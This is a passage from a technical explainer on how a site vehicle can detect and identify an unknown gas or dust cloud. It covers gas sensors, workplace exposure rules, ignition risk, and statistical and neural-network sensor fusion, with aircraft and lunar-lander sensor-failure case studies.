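Mixtures make matters worse. If each vapour makes up a share *X*ᵢ of the mixture and has a factor CFᵢ, the factor for the whole is

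CF = 1 / Σ(*X*ᵢ / CFᵢ).

RAE Systems gives the example of a vapour that is 5 per cent benzene and 95 per cent hexane. A PID reading of 100 corresponds to about 320 ppm in total, of which 16 ppm is benzene and 304 ppm is hexane. The benzene is at 32 times its limit, while the hexane is at only 6 times its own. Benzene therefore causes most of the hazard, but the PID reading does not show that it is present.

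A photoionisation detector (PID) reading still has some error even when the vapour is known. Gas Detectors USA's *PID Response Factor Table for 10.6 eV Sensors* gives a response factor of 10.8 for acetaldehyde, while RAE Systems gives 6, so a reading of 10 ppm could mean 108 ppm or 60 ppm, depending on the instrument. OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, tested a small PID in the laboratory and the field and judged it usable in the field with the proper factors, which can be chosen only if the vapour is known.

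Obscurants also interfere with the detector. RAE Systems reports that water vapour lowers the response of one of its models by about 20 per cent at 15,000 ppm and 40 per cent at 30,000 ppm. Saturated air, as in fog, holds roughly those amounts at 13°C and 24°C respectively. An inlet filter keeps out droplets and dirt, but a dirty filter can adsorb vapour and slow the response. None of these detectors measures particles, so every gas reading can be normal in a cloud of toxic dust.

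### Patterns from arrays and spectra

Arrays of metal-oxide sensors are used to identify gases from their pattern of responses. Each sensor contains a heated metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes when gases react with oxygen on its surface. *SmellNet* (2025), a dataset of everyday smells, notes that labels such as "carbon monoxide" on these sensors are the manufacturer's calibration labels, because each sensor responds to several families of vapour. This overlap is useful as long as different substances produce different patterns across the array. But the patterns drift as the sensors age, become poisoned or meet different temperatures and humidities, so software trained on earlier readings may misidentify a gas.

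Stand-off infrared spectroscopy is the only method here that can examine the cloud before it arrives. Each gas absorbs light at characteristic wavelengths, so an instrument that splits the incoming light into many narrow bands can look for those dips from a distance. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) does this with data from EMIT, an imaging spectrometer on the International Space Station that records 285 bands. The software simulates how each target gas would change the light and runs a matched filter for it. In the usual form, the filter's estimate of the amount of gas in a pixel is

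*α* = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ **t** / (**t**ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ **t**),

where **x** is the pixel's spectrum, **μ** the average background spectrum, **Σ** the background's covariance (how its bands vary together) and **t** the change that one unit of the gas would cause.

Suppose the cloud instead contains an unlisted gas, which changes the spectrum by **u**. On average the filter returns **u**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**t** / (**t**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**t**). If the two patterns overlap after this weighting, the result is above zero, and the software would report some of the listed gas where there was none. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* adds a check against this error. After a trained model has outlined a candidate plume, the software compares the light inside it with the background to estimate transmittance, then checks for methane's known absorption, which is weak at 1,650 to 1,700 nm and stronger at 2,100 to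 2,440 nm. A mismatch can rule out methane but can't identify the gas that caused the false match, and the target list includes only methane, ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide.

Identifying a gas also depends on estimating the background, meaning whatever lies under the plume. Software commonly does this by averaging every pixel outside the plume, which works badly if the plume is over warm concrete and most of the image is grass. *Improved Background Estimation for Gas Plume Identification in Hyperspectral Images* (2024) reports that a better estimate raised a neural network's median confidence in its identifications by 53.2 per cent, though higher confidence does not necessarily mean more correct answers. The images were also taken from the air, whereas a ground vehicle's sensor views the cloud from the side, through dust that may itself absorb infrared. Neither result shows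 that the site vehicle could identify its cloud in the 2 seconds before reaching it.

### Why an unlisted gas gets a familiar name

A library matcher compares a measured spectrum with each stored spectrum and reports the closest one, even if the true substance is missing from the library.

Trained classifiers have the same weakness, and their output can look more convincing. Many end with a softmax function, which turns a score *z* for each known gas into a probability, exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). The probabilities for the known gases always add up to 1, so none is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first gas a probability of 94 per cent. If the scores measure how well the reading fits each gas, scores of −6, −9 and −10 indicate a poor fit to all three, but they also give the first gas 94 per cent.

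Open-set recognition adds a way to reject the sample. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, built one for metal-oxide arrays. A neural network first reduces the sensor readings to a list of numbers, **f**, which the method scales to length 1. This removes most of the effect of the gas's strength and keeps the pattern. The method then measures the distance to the centre **μ** of each known gas,

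*D* = √[(**f** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**f** − **μ**)],

where **Σ** now describes how samples of that gas normally vary. A deviation counts for less in a direction where the gas varies widely anyway. If even the nearest gas is farther away than a threshold, the output is "unknown". The threshold is the distance within which 95 per cent of known samples fall in a separate validation set.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on wind-tunnel recordings of ten gases, made with 72 sensing elements. They trained it on six gases, held back the other four as unknowns, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the gases at each of five sensor positions. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of known samples, the best version detected 99.57 per cent of unknown samples, against 81.20 per cent for a softmax classifier that rejected samples whose highest class probability was low. Part of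 the gain depends on the network that feeds the method, since detection fell to 93.70 per cent with a simpler convolutional network.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor of this kind would miss virtually no threats, but their test was too narrow to support that. All the readings came from one set of sensors, each recording lasted 260 seconds, and the tunnel contained one gas at a time with no dust. The team left out the sensor position farthest from the source, mainly because the records were incomplete, but also because the signals there were close to the noise. The thin leading edge of a drifting cloud would give similarly weak signals. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2022) raises another concern about wind-tunnel data. If technicians record the gases on different days, each gas can acquire its own sensor baseline, and a classifier may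 learn to distinguish the days instead of the gases.

Rejection also has a cost. Suppose that 5 clouds in 100 contain an unlisted gas. At the reported rates the system would flag nearly all 5, plus about 5 of the other 95, so around half of its "unknown" results would be wrong. That is acceptable where a needless "unknown" costs a delay and a false name could cost a life. The classifier's output should still include the runner-up gases and the distance to each, because a response team can use them to decide what to test for next. (Unfamiliar objects in camera images raise the same problem of a forced answer.)

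### What US workplace law presumes

The US respiratory protection standard, 29 CFR 1910.134 (OSHA, 1998), requires employers to identify the hazard and reasonably estimate exposure. An employer that "cannot identify or reasonably estimate the employee exposure" must "consider the atmosphere to be IDLH" (immediately dangerous to life or health). CDC's *Immediately Dangerous To Life or Health (IDLH) Values* quotes OSHA's definition, which covers immediate threats to life, irreversible or delayed harm, and anything that would hinder a person's escape.

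For such air the standard allows either a full-face breathing apparatus that supplies air under pressure from a cylinder rated for at least 30 minutes, or a full-face mask on an air line with a reserve cylinder for escape. A filter mask does not qualify, because it stops only certain substances and supplies no oxygen. Mississippi State University's *Procedures for Immediately Dangerous to Life or Health (IDLH)* applies the presumption more widely, to substances that have no exposure limit and whose toxicity nobody can estimate. It also treats all air with less than 19.5 per cent oxygen as IDLH.

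A reasonable estimate does not have to come from a measurement. ISHN's *Air testing not only means to evaluate exposures* reproduces an interpretation in which OSHA calls personal air monitoring the most reliable method but accepts others. A site that has often sampled the dust on its haul road can plausibly treat another cloud from that road as known. The vehicle's software would need evidence beyond a similar appearance that the cloud came from there, such as the position of its source and the wind direction.

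*Hazardous waste operations and emergency response* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), or 29 CFR 1910.120, is a separate standard that covers first entry to hazardous waste sites. If the preliminary evaluation does not identify the hazards, the team must wear at least "an ensemble providing protection equivalent to Level B PPE", which means self-contained breathing apparatus and chemical-resistant clothing. They must also use direct-reading instruments, as appropriate, to check for IDLH conditions. If the evaluation gives enough information to justify lighter respiratory protection, each person must still carry an escape apparatus that lasts at least five minutes, a provision OSHA (1990) quotes in a letter to a contractor.

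Emergency responders who face a possible inhalation hazard must wear positive-pressure breathing apparatus until the person in charge determines "through the use of air monitoring" that less protection is enough. In another letter, OSHA explains that the rule is meant to protect people until someone has evaluated the nature and level of the exposure.

These rules protect employees, so they do not forbid sending an empty vehicle into the cloud, but they apply as soon as somebody has to walk in after it. If the site vehicle stops inside, the employer must send people with breathing apparatus to recover it or wait until the air has cleared, which is a reason to avoid stopping there. A sensible design records the cloud's status as "unidentified, presumed IDLH" and passes that status to the operator and to anyone working downwind. The status should remain, even if the PID reading is low, until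 a reasonable estimate of exposure, from measurement or from knowledge of the source, shows that the air is safe.

### The vehicle as a source of ignition

An electrically powered vehicle can ignite a flammable cloud through a sparking switch, a hot motor or brake, a damaged battery or a static discharge. The International Chemical Safety Cards' *Acrolein* entry prohibits sparks and open flames and calls for explosion-proof electrical equipment. NIOSH gives acrolein's flash point as −15°F (−26°C), so the liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite even in hard frost.

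Visibility helps in judging the risk from dust, but not from vapour. For particles much larger than the wavelength of light, the mass of dust per cubic metre is about *aρD*/3, where *a* is the extinction coefficient, *ρ* the density of the material and *D* the particle diameter. With *a* = 0.1 per metre, a density of 1,500 kg/m³ and a diameter of 20 µm, the cloud in the example would hold about 1 gram per cubic metre. Flour and similar dusts generally need tens of grams per cubic metre to explode, so a dust cloud with 30 m visibility is probably too thin to do so, although it may be far thicker near its source. A flammable vapour can be transparent, and a harmless-looking mist may be the visible part of a much larger leak.

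Explosion-protection rules require a site's operator to mark out in advance the areas where flammable gas or dust may occur, and to use only suitable equipment there. European rules divide these areas into zones by how often and how long the hazard is present, while US rules use classes and divisions. Equipment for a zone must match the gas group, which reflects how easily the gas ignites, and a temperature class, which sets a maximum temperature for exposed surfaces, from 85°C to 450°C. Manufacturers can put a motor in an enclosure strong enough to contain an internal explosion, or fill its housing with pressurized clean air. They can also limit the electrical energy in small sensors so that any spark is too weak to ignite the gas.

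An unidentified cloud may drift into an unclassified area, where ordinary vehicles are allowed. Nobody can confirm that a vehicle's certificate covers the gas without knowing which gas it is. A vehicle approved for propane may not be approved for hydrogen, which ignites far more easily, and approval for gas does not cover dust.

Switching the vehicle off when it meets the cloud does not reliably prevent ignition. Opening a circuit under load can make a spark, motors and brakes stay hot, and the sensor may take many seconds to detect flammable gas. The operator of a site where flammable leaks are credible should therefore have the vehicle certified for the worst gas stored there, or keep an uncertified vehicle out of every unidentified cloud.

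## Combine sensor readings by statistical rules

A site vehicle's lidar reports a surface at 20 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, while its radar picks up an echo from 35 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The lidar has measured the front of the dust, but the fusion software receives only the two distances and their standard deviations. If it treats both readings as measurements of the same object, the usual rule for combining them puts that object at 20.15 m, where there is nothing solid, with a stated error of 0.2 m.

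### Weights from variances

Inverse-variance weighting gives each reading a weight proportional to its precision, 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. For two readings,

*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

and the precision of the result is the sum of the two precisions.

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) derives these weights by finding the weighted average with the smallest variance. With weight α on the second reading and 1 − α on the first, the variance is (1 − α)²σ₁² + α²σ₂², which is smallest at α = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). The derivation needs only the variances, so the errors do not have to follow a bell curve. A poor sensor still gets some weight, because even a noisy reading adds information.

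The site vehicle's lidar reading of 20 m has a precision of 25, and its radar reading of 35 m has a precision of 0.25. The fused distance is (25 × 20 + 0.25 × 35)/25.25 = 20.15 m, with a standard deviation of 1/√25.25, or 0.2 m. The standard deviation depends only on the two variances, so it does not reflect the 15 m disagreement between the readings. It would still be 0.2 m if the radar had read 20.1 m.

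Pei and colleagues assume that the sensors have no systematic error and that their errors are uncorrelated. The object is 35 m away, so the lidar's 20 m reading is 15 m too short, and every further scan has the same error. Averaging ten such readings would shrink the stated error to 0.06 m, but the result would be no closer to 35 m.

The Kalman filter applies the same weighting over time, with its own prediction as one of the two readings. Suppose it tracks the radar echo alone and starts from 35 m with a variance of 4 m². A tenth of a second later the vehicle has moved 1 m closer, so the filter predicts 34 m. It raises the variance to 4.01 m² because the object may have moved too. The radar then measures 33.6 m, again with a variance of 4 m². The weight on the new reading, called the Kalman gain, is 4.01/(4.01 + 4), or almost exactly one half. The filter therefore moves its estimate halfway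 to the reading, to 33.8 m, and the standard deviation falls from 2 m to 1.4 m. A full filter uses matrices to estimate position and speed together.

The prediction is only as accurate as the assumed motion. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of something that was in Shanghai an hour ago. An aeroplane that has been flying west is probably near Wuhan now, but a hypersonic missile could be almost anywhere on Earth.

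### Which readings belong together

The errors of the lidar and radar readings combine to a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 2²) = 2.01 m, so the 15 m gap between the readings is about 7.5 standard deviations. If both sensors had measured the same surface, with errors that follow a bell curve, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a trillion pairs of readings. The readings therefore conflict, but the gap would be the same if either sensor were wrong or if, as here, both were right about different things.

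The software therefore has to identify which readings come from the same thing before it averages any of them, a step called data association. A common method calculates how many standard deviations separate each new reading from each existing track, then picks the set of pairings with the lowest total. Any reading that fits no existing track starts a new one. In the example, this method would keep two tracks, one at 20 m and one at 35 m, and the second would enter the unknown-object state.

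Suppose the vehicle holds its speed and the lidar keeps all its returns. After 1.3 seconds, the lidar gets its first echo from the object, at 22 m, along with one from the cloud's edge, now 7 m away. The radar track also predicts about 22 m, so the association step pairs it with the new echo. Inverse-variance weighting then gives a distance of about 22 m with an error of 0.2 m, and this time both the distance and the error are right.

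Association becomes unreliable when objects are closer together than a sensor can separate. If a person stands 1 m in front of a parked machine, the gap is smaller than the radar's 2 m error, so the software may add the machine's echo to the person's track.

### Gating, and the altitude readings that a lunar lander rejected

Gating limits how far a reading may lie from the prediction. For a single quantity the software calculates

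*d*² = (*z* − *ẑ*)² / *S*,

where *z* is the reading, *ẑ* the predicted reading and *S* the variance of the gap between them. A limit of *d*² = 9, or three standard deviations, admits 99.7 per cent of valid readings if the errors follow a bell curve. For several quantities at once, a matrix takes the place of *S* and the limit comes from the chi-squared distribution. The lidar's 20 m scores 56 against a radar track at 35 m, so the gate keeps it out of that track.

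A gate protects a track only while the prediction is more accurate than the readings the gate excludes. The Japanese company ispace (2023) lost a lunar lander when the prediction was less accurate. On 26 April 2023, the lander was descending towards the Moon when it passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude correctly rose sharply, and differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had expected. The software classed the readings as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. The lander slowed to the planned touchdown speed of less than 1 m/s, with an estimated altitude of zero, while it was still about 5 km above the surface. It continued down slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface.

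The filter was a safeguard against false altitudes from faulty hardware. ispace attributes the failure partly to changing the landing site after it completed the critical design review in February 2021. Its numerous landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route.

A gate needs some way to readmit a sensor. One way is to let *S* grow while the filter rejects readings, since the prediction becomes less certain without corrections. The gate then widens until the readings fit again. The software can also compare the rejected readings with each other. If they change as expected from the vehicle's motion, the prediction is more likely to be wrong than the sensor, because a stuck sensor would keep repeating one value.

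*AF-RLIO* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates a robot's movement from radar, lidar, GPS and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The system calculates a chi-squared score for how much the movement and speed from GPS differ from the values from the other sensors. It gives GPS full weight when the score is below a lower limit, gradually reduces its weight as the score rises, and drops GPS above an upper limit. On a recorded drive through a tunnel, the position error was 2.26 m with this method and 22.82 m with a single hard threshold. A version that accepted all GPS data failed outright.

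Qian and colleagues explain that a position estimate drifts during a long stretch without GPS, so even correct GPS readings may differ from it. A hard threshold can keep rejecting those readings, much as the lander's software did. Their comparison covers only one drive, though, and a better-chosen threshold might have narrowed the gap.

### When errors may be correlated

Two tracks can agree because they contain the same data. If the site vehicle sends a track to a second vehicle, which returns it as its own, the software has two matching estimates from one measurement. If two estimates have the same variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging halves the variance if ρ is 0 and does not reduce it if ρ is 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists track-to-track fusion, decentralised networks and the reuse of map data as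 cases in which the correlation is often unknown.

*On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing* (2010) states that no safe overestimate exists for the cross-covariance, which describes how two errors vary together. An engineer therefore cannot guess a cautious value for it, as they could for the variance of a single estimate.

Covariance intersection does without the cross-covariance. From estimates **a** and **b** with covariance matrices **A** and **B**, it forms

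**P**⁻¹ = ω**A**⁻¹ + (1 − ω)**B**⁻¹,

**x** = **P**[ω**A**⁻¹**a** + (1 − ω)**B**⁻¹**b**],

and chooses ω, between 0 and 1, to make **P** as small as possible. If **A** and **B** do not understate their own errors, **P** does not either, whatever the correlation. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the simplest case, two estimates of one quantity that both have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would give a variance of 0.5, whereas covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

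Covariance intersection is more useful when each estimate is accurate in a different direction. If one track has an error of 1 m in range and 3 m sideways, and another has the reverse, the method gives an error of 1.34 m in both directions. If the errors were known to be independent, the combined error would be 0.95 m. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* attributes this difference to not knowing the correlation.

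For a single quantity, covariance intersection selects the estimate with the smaller variance, here the lidar's 20 m, so it does not resolve the conflict between the lidar and the radar. Covariance union, a related method, is designed for estimates that contradict each other. It finds the smallest stated error that is large enough whichever estimate is correct. For the site vehicle it gives 27.6 m with a standard deviation of 7.6 m. That range covers both the dust front and the object, but it is centred on a spot where neither sensor detected anything, so two separate tracks are more useful to the planner.

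### Voting, and two frozen sensors

Voting gives every sensor equal weight. The table covers three hypothetical sensors whose errors are independent, each of which misses 1 per cent of objects and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty scenes.

| Sensors that must report an object | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 |
| Any two | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
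| All three | 3 in 100 | 1 in a million |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a popular compromise because it tolerates any single bad sensor, but it doesn't protect against two sensors going wrong in the same way.

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, describes Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which it meets the aircraft. About eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35°C, two of them froze and then gave constant readings of 4.2° and 4.6°.

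The flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed this check, the computers used only those two. Each had frozen at a value that was plausible in itself. But the aircraft's stall protection cuts in at a lower angle of attack as speed increases, and this threshold had fallen to 4.2° when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The angle of attack the computers were using was 0.3° higher, so they pushed the nose down. The aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over and returned it to level flight by pulling the stick fully back.

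The computers rejected the third sensor, the correct one, about a minute after the autopilot turned off. Comparing each reading with the average makes this likely. If the true angle was 2°, for example, the three readings would average 3.6°, and the correct one would be the farthest from that average, 1.6° away.

The crew then received a fault message about sensor 3. They switched off its data unit, found that nothing changed and switched it on again. Technicians on the ground looked at the transmitted values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The captain had to keep pulling on the stick for most of an hour, until the crew switched off unit 2. This put the flight controls into a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft landed safely.

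Sensors 1 and 2 had also frozen on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, in November 2008. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) reports that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors, and that water froze inside these two. Both stopped at identical values, which disabled the stall protection. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning. The crew, who were demonstrating the stall protection at low altitude, waited for it to act and then lost control. All seven people on board died, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French investigators.

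In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if the protection acted without cause. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation requires replacing certain sensors and doing a heating test on some of them.

A two-of-three vote could cause the same error in the site vehicle. If the camera's detector finds nothing in the grey image and the lidar gets no return from 35 m, the software rejects the radar echo by two votes to one. The lidar could not have detected a dark object at that distance, so the software should treat its missing return as an abstention.

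Bayes' rule does this automatically if the detection rates fit the conditions. Suppose an object is present in 10 per cent of such situations, and the radar reports 90 per cent of objects and gives a false echo in 1 per cent of empty scenes. A radar echo then raises the probability of an object to 91 per cent. In clear air, where the lidar might detect 99 per cent of objects, a lidar miss would cut it to 9 per cent. In the cloud, where the lidar might detect only 5 per cent, a miss would leave it at about 91 per cent.

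### What a shared cause costs

If three sensors each miss 1 per cent of objects independently, all three miss the same object 0.01³ of the time, or once in a million. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds all three. These shared misses occur 0.05 × 0.01 of the time, or 5 in 10,000. Independent misses add less than one in a million (0.0095³), so all three sensors miss the same object about 500 times as often as they would if all their misses were independent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor.

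Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would barely change the total miss rate, and neither would halving the independent misses. To reach about 1 in 100,000, the builder would have to cut the shared fraction from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The beta factor is hard to measure because joint misses are rare, and a single average does not show how much it depends on conditions. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of objects, and that half of these misses happen in clouds that blind both. Together they miss 0.5 per cent of objects, compared with 0.01 per cent if their misses were independent. Adding a radar that also misses 1 per cent of objects, but for reasons unrelated to dust, lowers the figure to 0.005 per cent. Three copies of one sensor offer no such benefit, and all three angle-of-attack sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft were the same model. Sensors of different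 types can still share a power supply, a dirty window or a piece of software, so a builder has to check for those links too.

### Dempster-Shafer theory and the mass for "don't know"

A probability of 0.5 that the way ahead is clear may be based on a thousand similar cases or on none. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases. For each sensor, it divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers, and mass on the full set means "don't know". For the space at 35 m, the possible answers are "object" and "clear". The radar might put 0.8 on "object" and 0.2 on "don't know". The lidar, which hardly reaches that far, might put 0.05 on "clear" and 0.95 on "don't know".

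Dempster's rule multiplies the masses in pairs and gives each product to the answers that both sets contain:

*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) / (1 − *K*),

where the sum covers every *B* and *C* whose overlap is *A*. The conflict, *K*, is the total of the products whose sets have no answer in common. Here *K* is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the result is 0.79 for "object", 0.01 for "clear" and 0.20 for "don't know". The support for an object is therefore at least 0.79 and at most 0.99, limits that the theory calls belief and plausibility.

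This result depends on a sensible choice of masses. If the designer had assigned 0.95 of the lidar's mass to "clear" and 0.05 to "don't know", as might be reasonable in clean air, the same rule would have given 0.17 for "object" and 0.79 for "clear".

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected that dividing by 1 − *K* can make a conclusion certain even when every source considers it very unlikely. In his counterexample, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and the product of their values for it is 0.0001. *K* is therefore 0.9999, and dividing 0.0001 by 1 − *K* gives the tumour a value of 1.

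Defenders of the rule say the inputs are at fault. Each doctor ruled out the other's preferred diagnosis by giving it zero, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities gives the same answer. Shafer's remedy is to discount each source according to its reliability. If both doctors are 90 per cent reliable, each keeps 90 per cent of the original masses and moves 0.1 to "don't know". The rule then gives 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.05 to "don't know".

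Others changed the rule itself. Ronald Yager's version assigns the conflict to "don't know", so combining the doctors' opinions would give "don't know" a value of 0.9999. Philippe Smets kept the conflict as a separate quantity, which can indicate that the true answer is missing from the list. Unlike Dempster's rule, Yager's can give different results depending on the order in which readings arrive, which is a drawback when sensors report in turn.

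Discounting deals with the main problem for a vehicle in dust, where no sensor can justifiably rule out an answer. The software should still report a high *K* to the planner, because the final masses alone do not show how strongly the sensors disagreed.

### Position tracking in smoke

A vehicle in a cloud also has to work out its own position, because an error in that position shifts everything on its map. Odometry estimates the vehicle's movement, often by matching each new scan to earlier ones. Smoke removes some of the lidar's points and adds false ones, so the match can fail.

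Qian and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot through dense artificial smoke outdoors and compared four ways of using its sensors, all of which included the inertial unit. They also tested the four methods on recorded drives through a tunnel and in snow. The table gives the position errors.

| Sensors used | Smoke | Tunnel | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 12.8 m | 21.67 m | 2.81 m |
| Radar | 0.67 m | 9.10 m | 10.95 m |
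| Both at all times | 0.63 m | 5.05 m | 11.46 m |
| Lidar, or radar when lidar degrades | 0.55 m | 2.59 m | 2.76 m |

In snow, using lidar and radar together all the time gave four times the error of lidar alone. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the radar's larger errors. In theory, an extra reading with the right weight cannot make the estimate worse on average, but this holds only if the stated variances are correct and the errors have no bias. In smoke, the main gain came from having radar. Switching between the two sensors was only 12 cm more accurate than radar alone, in a single test.

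*Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme, tested in a tunnel in Luleå, Sweden. A robot carried a lidar and six radars along an L-shaped path of about 26 m. The software produces five position estimates, one from the lidar and four from sets of one, two, four and six radars. Five filters each leave out a different estimate, and the software compares their results with those of a sixth filter that uses all five estimates. It discards any filter whose difference falls outside limits recalculated at every step, and combines the rest by inverse-variance weighting.

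Without smoke, the scheme had a root-mean-square error of 2.17, presumably in metres, which was 27 per cent lower than the 2.99 of a single filter that used every input. One front radar had a lower error than either, at 0.97, and the set of six radars had the highest, at 3.98. The reference path came from lidar odometry, which was also one of the inputs.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the run in light and dense fog from a theatrical fog machine. Lidar odometry failed, while the fused estimate continued. They plotted the paths and compared them with tape measurements but gave no error figures for these runs, so the 27 per cent improvement is not evidence of how the method performs in smoke.

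The weights in this scheme also assume that the five estimates have uncorrelated errors, but four of them use the front radar. If mud covered that radar, all four would share the fault, and the correct lidar estimate could look like the outlier, as the third sensor did on the Lufthansa flight.

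## Combine sensors in a trained network

Statistical rules need a variance for each sensor and a way to match readings to objects. A neural network can learn equivalents of both from recordings in which people have marked the objects, and most recent detectors for road vehicles work this way. They combine features, lists of numbers a network computes to describe a patch of an image or a region of space.

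### Merging on an overhead grid

Many designs bring the sensors together on a grid that divides the ground around the vehicle into cells. A typical network does this in five steps:

1. An image network computes features for each patch of the camera picture.
2. For each patch, the network estimates the probability of each possible distance. It copies the patch's features into the cells along that line of sight, multiplied by those probabilities.
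3. Another network groups the lidar points into small boxes, computes features for each box and flattens the boxes onto the same grid. Radar echoes go through a similar process.
4. A fusion layer joins all the features in a cell and mixes them with those of neighbouring cells.
5. A detection head turns the result into boxes, each with a class, position, size and confidence.

*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of step 4. Each cell holds 256 numbers from the camera and 1,536 from lidar and radar, and the fusion layer reduces all of these to 1,536.

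In the site vehicle's cloud, the first problem occurs at step 2, because a grey image gives little indication of distance. If the probability for the correct cell falls from 0.8 to 0.05, the object's camera features in that cell shrink by a factor of 16. Meanwhile, the lidar produces strong features at 20 m, where the cloud begins, and the fusion layer weights them as it would in clean air.

### Object queries

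Other designs start from a set of queries. Each query is a list of numbers that stands for one candidate object, with a reference point in space. The network projects that point into the camera image and onto the lidar grid, then compares the query **q** with the features it finds there. Each feature *i* has a key **k**ᵢ, used for the comparison, and a value **v**ᵢ, which carries its content. The query collects

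Σ *w*ᵢ**v**ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(**q**·**k**ᵢ/√*D*) / Σ exp(**q**·**k**ⱼ/√*D*)

and *D* is the length of the lists. After several rounds, the network converts each query into a box or discards it.

These weights change with the scene, unlike those of a simple fusion layer, but they always add up to 1, even if every feature is corrupt. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin et al., 2026) also points out that such weights depend on the features' content, not the sensor's physical condition. A dust front that resembles a wall can therefore get a high weight.

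### Why clean training data favours one sensor

A simple linear model shows how the imbalance arises. If the lidar's typical error is a tenth of the camera's, training on clean data gives the two sensors the same weights as the inverse-variance rule, 0.99 and 0.01. A lidar reading from a dust front then pulls the estimate to the front, as it does under that rule. An engineer could raise the lidar's variance in a Kalman filter, but the trained weights are fixed. Also, once the network can detect most of the labeled objects from lidar, little error remains to correct, so training does little to improve the camera's part of the network.

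The benchmark nuScenes-R (2023) showed this by removing or restricting sensors in nuScenes, a large set of recorded drives with six cameras, lidar and radar. The table gives mean average precision for four camera-lidar detectors. Thai and colleagues measured the MoME results again and collected the others.

| Detector | All sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
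| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |

All four rely on lidar. TransFusion gets its candidate objects from the lidar and refines them with the images, so without lidar it has nothing to refine. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to ten types of degradation and found that robustness depended strongly on how a detector fused its sensors.

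Camera-radar networks instead rely more on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on nuScenes, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They used software to degrade one sensor's data at a time, blurring or distorting the images or making the radar data wrong, incomplete or cluttered.

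The score of the detector CRN fell by a quarter with the worst images, from 47.3 to about 35.3, and by 8 per cent with the worst radar data, from 57.5 to 53.0. The starting scores differ, so only the relative losses are comparable. One depth estimator's average error grew more than fivefold with bad images but by only 13 per cent with bad radar data. Moderate blur was often nearly as harmful as the strongest blur.

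Zhou and colleagues conclude that fusion does not by itself guarantee robustness. They explain that these detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This protects against false radar echoes but would be dangerous for the site vehicle, because if the network finds no object in the grey camera image, it may discard even an accurate radar echo from 35 m. A detector that tolerates bad radar data may do so because it makes little use of radar.

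The study altered only the front camera's images. CRN's score levelled off near 35 under several kinds of blur, perhaps because the other cameras' unaltered images still contributed to it. If so, the loss straight ahead would be greater than the drop in the average score.

### Dropping sensors at random in training

A common remedy is to blank out one sensor's data at random during training, so that the network has to find objects with the rest. CMT uses a version called masked-modal training. Without lidar, CMT scored 38.3 and SparseFusion scored zero, although their scores on clean data were nearly the same. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

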